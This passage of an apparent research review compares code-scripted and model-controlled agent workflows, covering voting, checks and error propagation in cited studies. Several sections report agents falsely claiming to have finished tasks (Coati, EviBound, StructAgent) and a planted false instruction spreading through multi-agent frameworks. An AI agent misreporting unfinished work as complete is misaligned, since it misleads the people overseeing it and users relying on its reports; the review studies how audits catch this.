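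Qi and colleagues attribute the results to running the required steps in order. That may explain part of the results, but the data can't show how much.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how MAKER, a workflow run by code, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with an unreliable model. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. In earlier tests, models working alone had failed within a few hundred moves.

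The program divides the job into single moves. For each move, a new call to the model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The program repeats the call until one answer has appeared three more times than any other. It discards replies that are too long or incorrectly formatted, because these are more often wrong.

If each vote is right with probability p, a wrong move has to compete with the right one, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, then the chance of completing s moves without error is at least

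(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

under the assumption that votes are independent. Suppose one vote in a thousand is wrong. With a single vote per move, the chance of getting through a million moves is practically zero. A lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

Voting works so well because the right move is by far the most likely answer at almost every step. But the errors weren't fully independent. Some moves received more pairs of wrong votes than chance would predict, particularly when the program accepted long replies or repaired badly formed ones, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

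The same method would make many hallucinations worse. Suppose a single call to the model gives the wrong year for the bridge, 1912, 60% of the time and the right year, 1921, only 25% of the time. If the program keeps calling the model until one of these two years leads by three votes, it will return 1912 about 93% of the time.

MAKER measures process errors and has almost no bearing on false content. Each prompt already contains a strategy that solves the puzzle, and Meyerson and colleagues accept that ordinary code could solve it. They chose the puzzle to separate carrying out instructions from working out what to do. The program also splits up the work, tracks the position, holds the votes and discards suspicious replies, so the result reflects the combined effect of several changes. Small steps and voting depend on each other, because two calls rarely produce the same long sequence of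 moves and voting on longer sequences soon becomes too expensive.

### Changing only who controls the steps

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) is the cleanest test of control flow. It compares two versions of a system that translates programs into Python from COBOL, an old language that many banks and governments still use. In one version, code fixes the order of the tools, tests and retries, while in the other, the model chooses them. Both versions use the same models, prompts, tools and tests.

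They measured task success in two ways. Accuracy is the share of tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original program. The success rate is stricter because it counts a run as successful only if the translation works without errors and passes every test.

| Model | Accuracy, code-run | Accuracy, model-run | Success rate, code-run | Success rate, model-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
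| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% |

Scripting made almost no difference to accuracy, and the model-run version had the higher success rate with all three models. In the worst runs, the script raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. Its clearest advantage was cost. For one group of programs, a successful translation cost about $40 with the script and more than $140 without it.

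These differences in correctness are very small, even allowing for some bookkeeping errors in the paper. For example, the failed tests listed for each group of programs add up to 201 for the script and 208 for the model-run version, but the table gives totals of 154 and 174. Both versions could run the translated programs against the same tests, so a model that took an unusual route could still find and fix its mistakes.

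In another trial, the script did clearly worse. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulated customer-service conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a set procedure for each kind of request. One version used LangGraph, the framework in which a developer defines the steps as a graph. The other put the whole procedure in the prompt and let the model follow it. Each version handled 200 conversations for each kind of request.

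| Task | Failed conversations, LangGraph | Failed conversations, procedure in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 24.0% | 11.5% |
| Technical support for Zoom | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims | 17.0% | 5.0% |

A conversation failed if a Claude judge gave it three points or fewer out of five for completing the procedure. The judge also scored the accuracy of information, where the lowest score meant fabricated details. The LangGraph version scored worse on accuracy in all three tasks, and GPT-4.1's scores for the same conversations showed the same pattern. This measures false content more directly than most results do, but the score also covers details that an agent forgot or misused, and both judges are language models that miss some errors.

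The LangGraph version was only partly code-run. Whenever the procedure branched, another model call chose the branch, so a model still made the decisions that were most likely to go wrong. The script also gave each call the instructions for just one step, which keeps prompts short but can prevent the model from seeing how a customer's answer affects the rest of the procedure. In one conversation, the agent asked the same question three times before it offered any options.

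Dennis and colleagues conclude that good models no longer need this kind of framework for set procedures. Their results support that for conversations where nearly every branch requires judgment, but not for decisions a loop can make without any, such as whether to fetch the eighth page of a report. As in the COBOL trial, the scripted version was cheaper. Putting the whole procedure in every prompt cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation.

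### False content and false reports of success

Choi and colleagues measured hallucination directly in a version of TravelPlanner that uses live web searches. They counted a plan as free of hallucination if every travel detail came from the search results and a model judge could confirm each one on the web. They compared ATLAS with ReAct and with a single agent that handled the whole task.

| Plans without hallucinated details | First plan | After one round of feedback | After two rounds of feedback |
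|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 65.0% | 62.2% | 65.6% |
| ReAct | 76.2% | 74.4% | 76.1% |
| ATLAS | 76.1% | 84.4% | 92.2% |

On the first plan, ATLAS performed no differently from ReAct, despite its scripted loop and model checkers. Its advantage appeared only after each system received outside feedback listing the constraints its plan had broken. ATLAS used this feedback much better, perhaps because its program could start another search when the checker found something missing. The judge used the same underlying model as the planners, so it may also have missed some of their errors.

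Other studies count false reports of success, but they test a final check rather than the control flow. *Coati* (2026) tests an agent of the same name that operates phone apps, with and without an audit of each claim to have finished a task. Without the audit, 9 of 112 claims were false (8.0%), compared with 16 of 299 accepted claims (5.4%) with it. This difference could be due to chance. The audit rejected 61 claims. The agent went on to complete 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21, which is more useful than a false claim of success.

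*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) reports a much larger effect, but from only eight research tasks. An agent without checks claimed success on all eight, and none of the claims had evidence that a program could verify. With a check after each run, two of eight claims were unsupported. Adding a second check before each run reduced the number of unsupported claims to zero, partly by blocking one task. The paper calls these unsupported claims hallucinations, although they concern whether the work was done, not whether its findings are true.

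*StructAgent* (2026) gives one similar example. An agent had to fill in the host cities for 21 conferences and claimed to have finished after eight. An auditor checked the spreadsheet cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 cells had a city. Such a check can count the filled cells, but some of the cities in them may still be wrong.

None of these trials compares how many fabricated citations or unsupported claims the two kinds of workflow produce in written reports. The evidence that a script reduces false content in a job like the eight-source report is therefore indirect.

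### Control flow, checks and expert knowledge

Most of the comparisons changed several things at once.

| Comparison | What it measured | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Source Code Agent and ReAct, Qiu and colleagues | Broken constraints, task success | Rules in code, stored state, combined tools |
| Source Code Agent and ATLAS, Qiu and colleagues | Broken constraints | Rules in code instead of a model checker, with much of the control flow in code in both |
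| Diagnosis before and after scripting, Qiu and colleagues | Process errors, false-positive tickets | New guards, and possibly other changes over time |
| LLM-as-Code and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qi and colleagues | Task success | The whole desktop agent |
| MAKER and a model working alone, Meyerson and colleagues | Process errors | Step size, voting, discarded replies |
| COBOL translation, Lwin and Kumar | Task success | Nothing by design |
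| Customer service, Dennis and colleagues | Task success, accuracy of information | How much of the procedure each call received |
| ATLAS and ReAct with live search, Choi and colleagues | False content | Model checkers, extra searches |

Scripted control flow on its own probably has little effect on correctness when good tests are available. The best evidence for this is the COBOL trial, where the effect was close to zero. Scripting should reduce skipped steps much more, because a loop runs on every file, while the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often skipped some. How much that improves the final answer depends on what the skipped files contained.

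Checks explain more of the drop in fabrication than the scripted order of steps does. At Alibaba, removing the guards brought back the invented causes, even though the script still set the order. A developer could put some of those guards around a model-run agent, for example by refusing any ticket that names a file that doesn't exist. Repeating a model's check helps less. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ATLAS passed 29.4% of the validation tasks with one round of checking, 31.1% with up to three and 32.2% with up to five. Allowing new searches after three rounds of checking raised the score from 31.1% to 44.4%, because a new search can find a missing flight and another review of the plan can't.

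Expert knowledge of the benchmark's rules may account for most of the remaining gain on TravelPlanner. If the Source Code Agent's results come from the validation set, it beat ATLAS by 22 plans, and telling ATLAS two rules in plain text cut that lead by 18. This estimate is rough because it compares two teams' separate experiments. But Choi and colleagues also cite a system that passed 93.9% of TravelPlanner's tasks with the much older GPT-4, by giving a formal solver precise versions of all the rules in advance.

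The three contributions interact, because a script can create the evidence that a check needs. In one of *Coati*'s tasks, the agent had to hide every listing marked "Sold". In one run, it hid one of the six and claimed to have finished, and an audit of the final screen accepted the claim because the other five were further down the list. In another run, the agent hid all six, but the audit rejected its claim three times because no single screen showed them all. When the surrounding program ran the loop, it could give the audit a record of which listings it had handled and whether it had reached the end of the list, and every run succeeded.

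## What scripting leaves unsolved

Suppose the third of the eight web pages gives traffic on the bridge as 12,000 vehicles a day, but the leaf call that summarises it writes 21,000. The reply has the required form, so the program files the finding under the right address. A second call compares that figure with the design capacity on the fifth page, 15,000 vehicles a day, and works out that the bridge carries 40% more traffic than intended. A third call concludes that the bridge is badly overloaded and the city should replace it. An evaluator then looks for contradictions in the report and finds none.

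Every step ran once and in the right order, but the conclusion is wrong. The conclusion no longer contains the number 21,000, so a program can't search page three for it. A quotation check right after the summary would have caught the error, because no sentence on page three contains that number.

### How an error changes form between steps

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) described a similar effect within a single answer. While working out a flight route, ChatGPT wrote that there were three options when there were two, then invented a flight as the third. In a separate session, it correctly identified the flight as nonexistent.

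Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured the effect in a scripted pipeline of four calls to GPT-4o mini. The first call extracted figures from a company's financial filing, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a short narrative and the fourth reviewed it. Each call received only the text from the one before. After the first step, a program planted 346 errors across 140 questions, mostly by raising or lowering an amount by 15% to 40%. GPT-4o and ordinary code then each checked for the errors at every stage. GPT-4o had no access to the filing, so it could only judge whether a claim was plausible. The code compared the numbers with known correct values.

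| Text checked | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the code found |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In the final report, neither checker found 82 of the 346 errors. Singh and Pawar count all 82 as surviving undetected, but some may never have reached the report, because a short narrative omits many figures. In a later experiment with a different model, only 60.7% of the planted errors still appeared in the final text when nothing checked for them.

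That later experiment ran the same code-based check either at the end or after every step. Checking at the end left 58.4% of the errors in the report, while checking after every step left 16.2%. With the end check, 20.0% of reports had no planted error, compared with 68.6% when the check ran after every step.

Singh and Pawar's comparison can't support their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, because the end check could only record errors, not correct them or hold back the report. A final check that returned the report for revision might do much better, since the code still found two thirds of the errors in the finished reports of the first experiment. A real system would also have to find the correct values in the source, whereas this one had the benchmark's reference values.

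They also recommend investing in the check after the first step, which flagged 75.4% of the errors. But 70.2% of the errors still appeared in the text the next call wrote, so flagging an error often didn't remove it. The share fell to 24.6% after the second check, compared with 65.9% at the same stage without checks. In 87 of 266 interventions, the wrong value disappeared but the right one never replaced it. A program that substituted the right value itself, instead of asking the next call to do so, should avoid many of these failures. The experiment didn't test handoffs that keep each figure with its source, which the eight-source program can do.

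An error does more damage when many steps depend on the same text. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six multi-agent frameworks by planting a false notice in the first agent's instructions. The notice was an outdated announcement about a data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, even where some agents were assigned to review. In LangGraph and CrewAI, where a central agent hands out the work, a notice planted with the central agent reached every agent, while one planted with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

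They model the spread like an infection. If n of the agents that feed into another agent already repeat the error, and each has a chance β of passing it on, the chance that the next agent adopts it in that round is

1 − (1 − β)^n

For groups where all agents exchange messages, Xie and colleagues estimate β at 0.37, so three agents repeating the error would pass it on 75% of the time. In every arrangement they fitted, an agent had at most a 2.5% chance of dropping the error each round. Ordinary hallucinations probably spread less easily, because the notice was part of an agent's instructions, which models are trained to follow.

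In the eight-source report, the call that summarizes page three is in a similar position to a worker. A mistake in the summary calls' shared instructions could affect all eight summaries.

Detecting an error isn't enough to stop it spreading. In another of their tests, a protective layer screened messages but couldn't block them or send them back. With this layer, the final result was free of the planted falsehood in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no protection.

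### When the script itself is wrong

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example that shows several ways a script can fail. The script decides whether an insurer should pay for a GLP-1 drug, a treatment for diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's chart and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood-sugar measurement, the body mass index (BMI), and whether earlier treatments failed. Code then approves anyone with diabetes, and anyone with a BMI of at least 30 whose earlier treatments failed. It refuses everyone else.

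The field for earlier treatments allows only true or false. If the chart doesn't mention earlier treatments, the model still has to choose, and "false" means a refusal for a patient without diabetes. The script needs another branch that sends these cases to a person.

The published code also omits the specification's rule that the BMI must be between 10 and 100. It checks the range of only the blood-sugar value. Unless the extraction step applies the BMI limit, a BMI of 26.0 misread as 260 would count as obesity. If the model wrongly records a diabetes diagnosis, the code approves the drug every time, because a range check cannot detect that a value of "true" is wrong.

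Sometimes the requirement leaves out a rule. Mandl and colleagues point out that the requirement for their bank-account validator doesn't mention case, so two versions could pass every check even though one accepts lower-case letters and the other rejects them.

Choosing the wrong branch can also affect every later step. In the insurance conversations that Dennis and colleagues studied, misclassifying a claim at the start led to the wrong questions, then the wrong decision about coverage and an unresolved claim. The script ran each branch correctly once the model had chosen it.

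A script's inputs can change after the developer has written it. *Progressive Crystallization* describes a script for network operations that broke when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system switched to a version that called a model to read the new format, and returned to the script after a run of successes. This worked because the script failed visibly. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the script might have kept running with the wrong values.

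### Scripting only the first steps

A developer can script the start of a job and let the model decide the rest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, offer a theory of where to stop. Each scripted stage shortens the part the model must manage alone, but is also something that can go wrong. They add the two risks as negative logarithms of the chances of success:

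F(m) = m · c + κ(L − ms)

Here m is the number of scripted stages, c is the overhead of one stage, L is the length of the job, s is the length of a stage, and κ is the risk in the part left to the model. The best m minimizes F. Another stage is worth adding only while it reduces κ by more than c.

For example, suppose a job has five stages, and each scripted stage succeeds 90% of the time.

| Scripted stages | All scripted stages succeed | Model completes the rest | Whole job succeeds |
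|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 65% | 58.5% |
| 2 | 81% | 78% | 63.2% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 86% | 62.7% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 93% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 59.0% | Nothing left | 59.0% |

Scripting two stages is best in this invented case. A model that worked better alone would gain less from each scripted stage, so the best number of stages would be lower. The rule assumes that the stages are alike, that each extra one helps less than the last, and that adding one doesn't affect the earlier ones. If those assumptions fail, there may be several peaks, and a developer has to test the options directly.

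The theory gives no reason to stop early when ordinary code can carry out a stage by itself. Fetching a page from a list almost never fails, so c is close to zero and scripting the stage barely reduces reliability.

Wang and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated agents that draw random numbers and try to reach a total of 100. As the researchers scripted more of the task, success rose and then fell, and stronger agents peaked with less scripting. This confirms that the formula describes the simulation, which had much the same structure as the formula.

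The model GLM-5 also received workflows of one to ten steps for tasks on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. The pass rate was highest with six steps, but the comparison covered only 32 tasks, with one attempt per task at each length. A pass rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, so the best number of steps is uncertain.

Only one real task, designing a scheduler for model requests, supports the claim that scripting just the first steps can work better than scripting all of them. The agent finished the task when given three initial steps, but when given the full workflow it kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished.

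In the Terminal-Bench runs, another model wrote the workflow as a numbered list in the prompt, and no program enforced the steps. The results are therefore evidence about overly detailed instructions, and only indirectly about workflows run by code.

In another of their experiments, which measured hallucination, a model described charts from incomplete data, with up to ten extra rules in its prompt. When the rules required more analysis regardless of what the data could support, the share of descriptions with unsupported claims rose from 20% to nearly 90% as rules were added. When the rules required the model to respect the limits of the data, the share stayed near 35%. Each rate comes from about 18 descriptions graded by another model, so the exact values are uncertain, but the rise is large. It suggests that a developer can make a leaf call less accurate by demanding more detail than its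 source contains.

### Scripts that models write

Models can also write the scripts. In Compiled AI, a developer describes a workflow and a model writes a short function that fits into a tested template. The result must pass a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison with known answers. If it fails, the model tries again. The finished code runs without a model, except where the workflow includes a bounded model call for a step such as reading a doctor's notes.

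Trooskens and colleagues tested generated code on 400 tasks that required turning a request into the right function call. The code completed 384. The other 16 would have returned wrong values without an error message, but comparing the output with known answers caught them. Generating the code took 9,600 tokens, while asking a model directly took 552 tokens each time, so the code uses fewer tokens overall once the same job has run about 17 times.

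They also tested the approach on 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and poor scans.

| Method | Key fields right | Line items right |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code with fixed text patterns and no model | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Generated code that calls a model to extract the fields | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| One direct model call | 80.0% | 74.5% |

Code without a model did badly because finding a customer's name or an amount on an unfamiliar invoice takes judgment. Adding model calls made the code as accurate on key fields as calling the model directly, and somewhat more accurate on line items. But it still got a fifth of the key fields wrong.

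Fixed code makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a model reads 10,000 invoices and gets 200 of the dates wrong, roughly at random. A script that reads 03/04 as 4 March might get the dates wrong on 500 invoices from British suppliers, and it would get the same 500 wrong on every run. Two runs would agree perfectly, so the 100% reproducibility that Trooskens and colleagues report for their generated code is no evidence that its answers are right. A script's errors are easier to repair, however, since correcting one line fixes all 500 dates.

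*Progressive Crystallization* adds criteria for when an agent's work is ready to become code. A procedure becomes partly scripted after at least ten successful runs, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs and no safety violations. It can drop its remaining model calls after 50 more successes if the model's classifications are at least 99% consistent, the rules replacing those calls cover every input seen so far, and a person has reviewed the logic. Failures and safety violations move the procedure back to an earlier stage.

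The system handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month at Microsoft. After eight months, code without a model ran about 45% of the jobs, partly scripted workflows ran 30%, and agents ran 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. The shift toward scripted jobs could explain most of that saving, because they use far fewer tokens.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Fewer than 5% of the repairs were unnecessary, but there is no comparison with agents handling the same incidents and no separate error rate for each kind of workflow.

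Meeting the promotion rules doesn't exclude rare failures either. Even if none of the first ten runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A situation that arises once in 100 runs has about a 55% chance of not appearing in the first 60, so the script may have no branch for it. Consistent results can also be wrong, since a model may misclassify the same fault every time. The system generates its acceptance tests from runs it counted as successful, so they would preserve a mistake that nobody had noticed. Human review is the main protection against this.

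### The case for leaving the model in charge

Developers can't write down the steps of some jobs in advance. A programmer who is debugging chooses each test after seeing the last result, and a researcher may drop the original question halfway through. A script for such work either fixes an order of steps that turns out to be wrong or leaves the choice of every step to the model.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compares scripted workflows with one continuous session on machine-learning engineering, in which an agent builds and improves programs that make predictions from data. All versions used the same model, hardware and 24-hour limit. In the scripted versions, a program decided which earlier solution the model should work on next, such as the latest or the best so far. In the continuous session, the model made those decisions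 itself. The harness gave it a few tools and prompted it to continue whenever it stopped.

The single session earned medal-level scores more often than any of the scripted searches. Its average ranking against human competitors was statistically indistinguishable from those of two of the searches. Brilliantov and colleagues then compared it with four published harnesses, and none beat it with any of the leading models tested. One harness did better on average with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance.

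Extra coordination sometimes hurt performance. On one set of tasks, the single session earned medals on 55.7%, while three copies working in parallel and messaging each other earned them on 33.3%. The study's largest gain came from letting the model run commands and see the results itself, which earlier harnesses had done for it.

This is strong evidence that a good model can manage a day's work without a script for the search. But the agents could measure their progress, because ordinary code scored each solution on data with known answers. Anthropic's 1,000 agents had an even stricter test in Lean, where work counted as done only if it passed a proof checker. An agent writing a report on eight web pages has no comparable score, and could spend a day improving the rest of the report while leaving a false claim in place.

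Scripts also take work to maintain, and a new model can make that work unnecessary. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), parts of a harness that compensate for a model's weaknesses tend to become redundant as models improve. For example, the Pharos system dropped several components of another system, Danus. A task longer than the model's context window still needs some harness.

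Better models can also follow longer procedures from the prompt alone. The insurance procedure in the trial by Dennis and colleagues had 55 steps but took up only about 2% of the available context. Dennis and colleagues limit their argument against scripts to leading models in conversations with a set procedure. They say that smaller models may still need a script, and so may jobs that use several models or change data in outside systems.

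A theoretical result also suggests that scripts will keep some value. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to carry out every step of a procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure. A model may need to be larger to reproduce what the harness does than to carry out any single step. The result is about what models can compute in principle, so it doesn't show how often the largest current models reach this limit.

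### What a guarantee is worth

Qi and colleagues reply that even a better model's errors compound over a long job, so it can't match the guarantee that a loop in code provides. The practical case for such a loop is still fairly good. Claude Fable 5, the most thorough agent Smyth and colleagues tested in 2026, covered every file in fewer than half of its runs, and a loop over the files would have taken very little work to write.

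The reply is weaker for agents that notice and repair their mistakes. If a job has 200 decisions and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all are right is 13%. If the agent also repairs nine in ten of its errors before they matter, the chance that no error remains is 82%. Qi and colleagues are right that this chance falls as the job gets longer, but how fast it falls depends on both how often the agent errs and how well it recovers. With a very accurate model, the guarantee may not be worth the work of writing and maintaining the script.

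A script also guarantees only that its steps run as written. A loop over a list of eight addresses will run eight times even if the developer chose the wrong eight.

A team can often get the same guarantee without fixing the order of steps. The model could fetch and read the pages in any order, while a program blocks the report until the log shows that the model has fetched all eight. Mandl and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, where the model works freely and a check runs only when the model's result is about to affect a later step or the outside world. They advise using it mainly where checking a result takes much less work than producing it.

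A check at the end is too late for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment. Code has to test the conditions before such an action runs, as Alibaba's program does when it blocks a memory copy on a server that is still in use.
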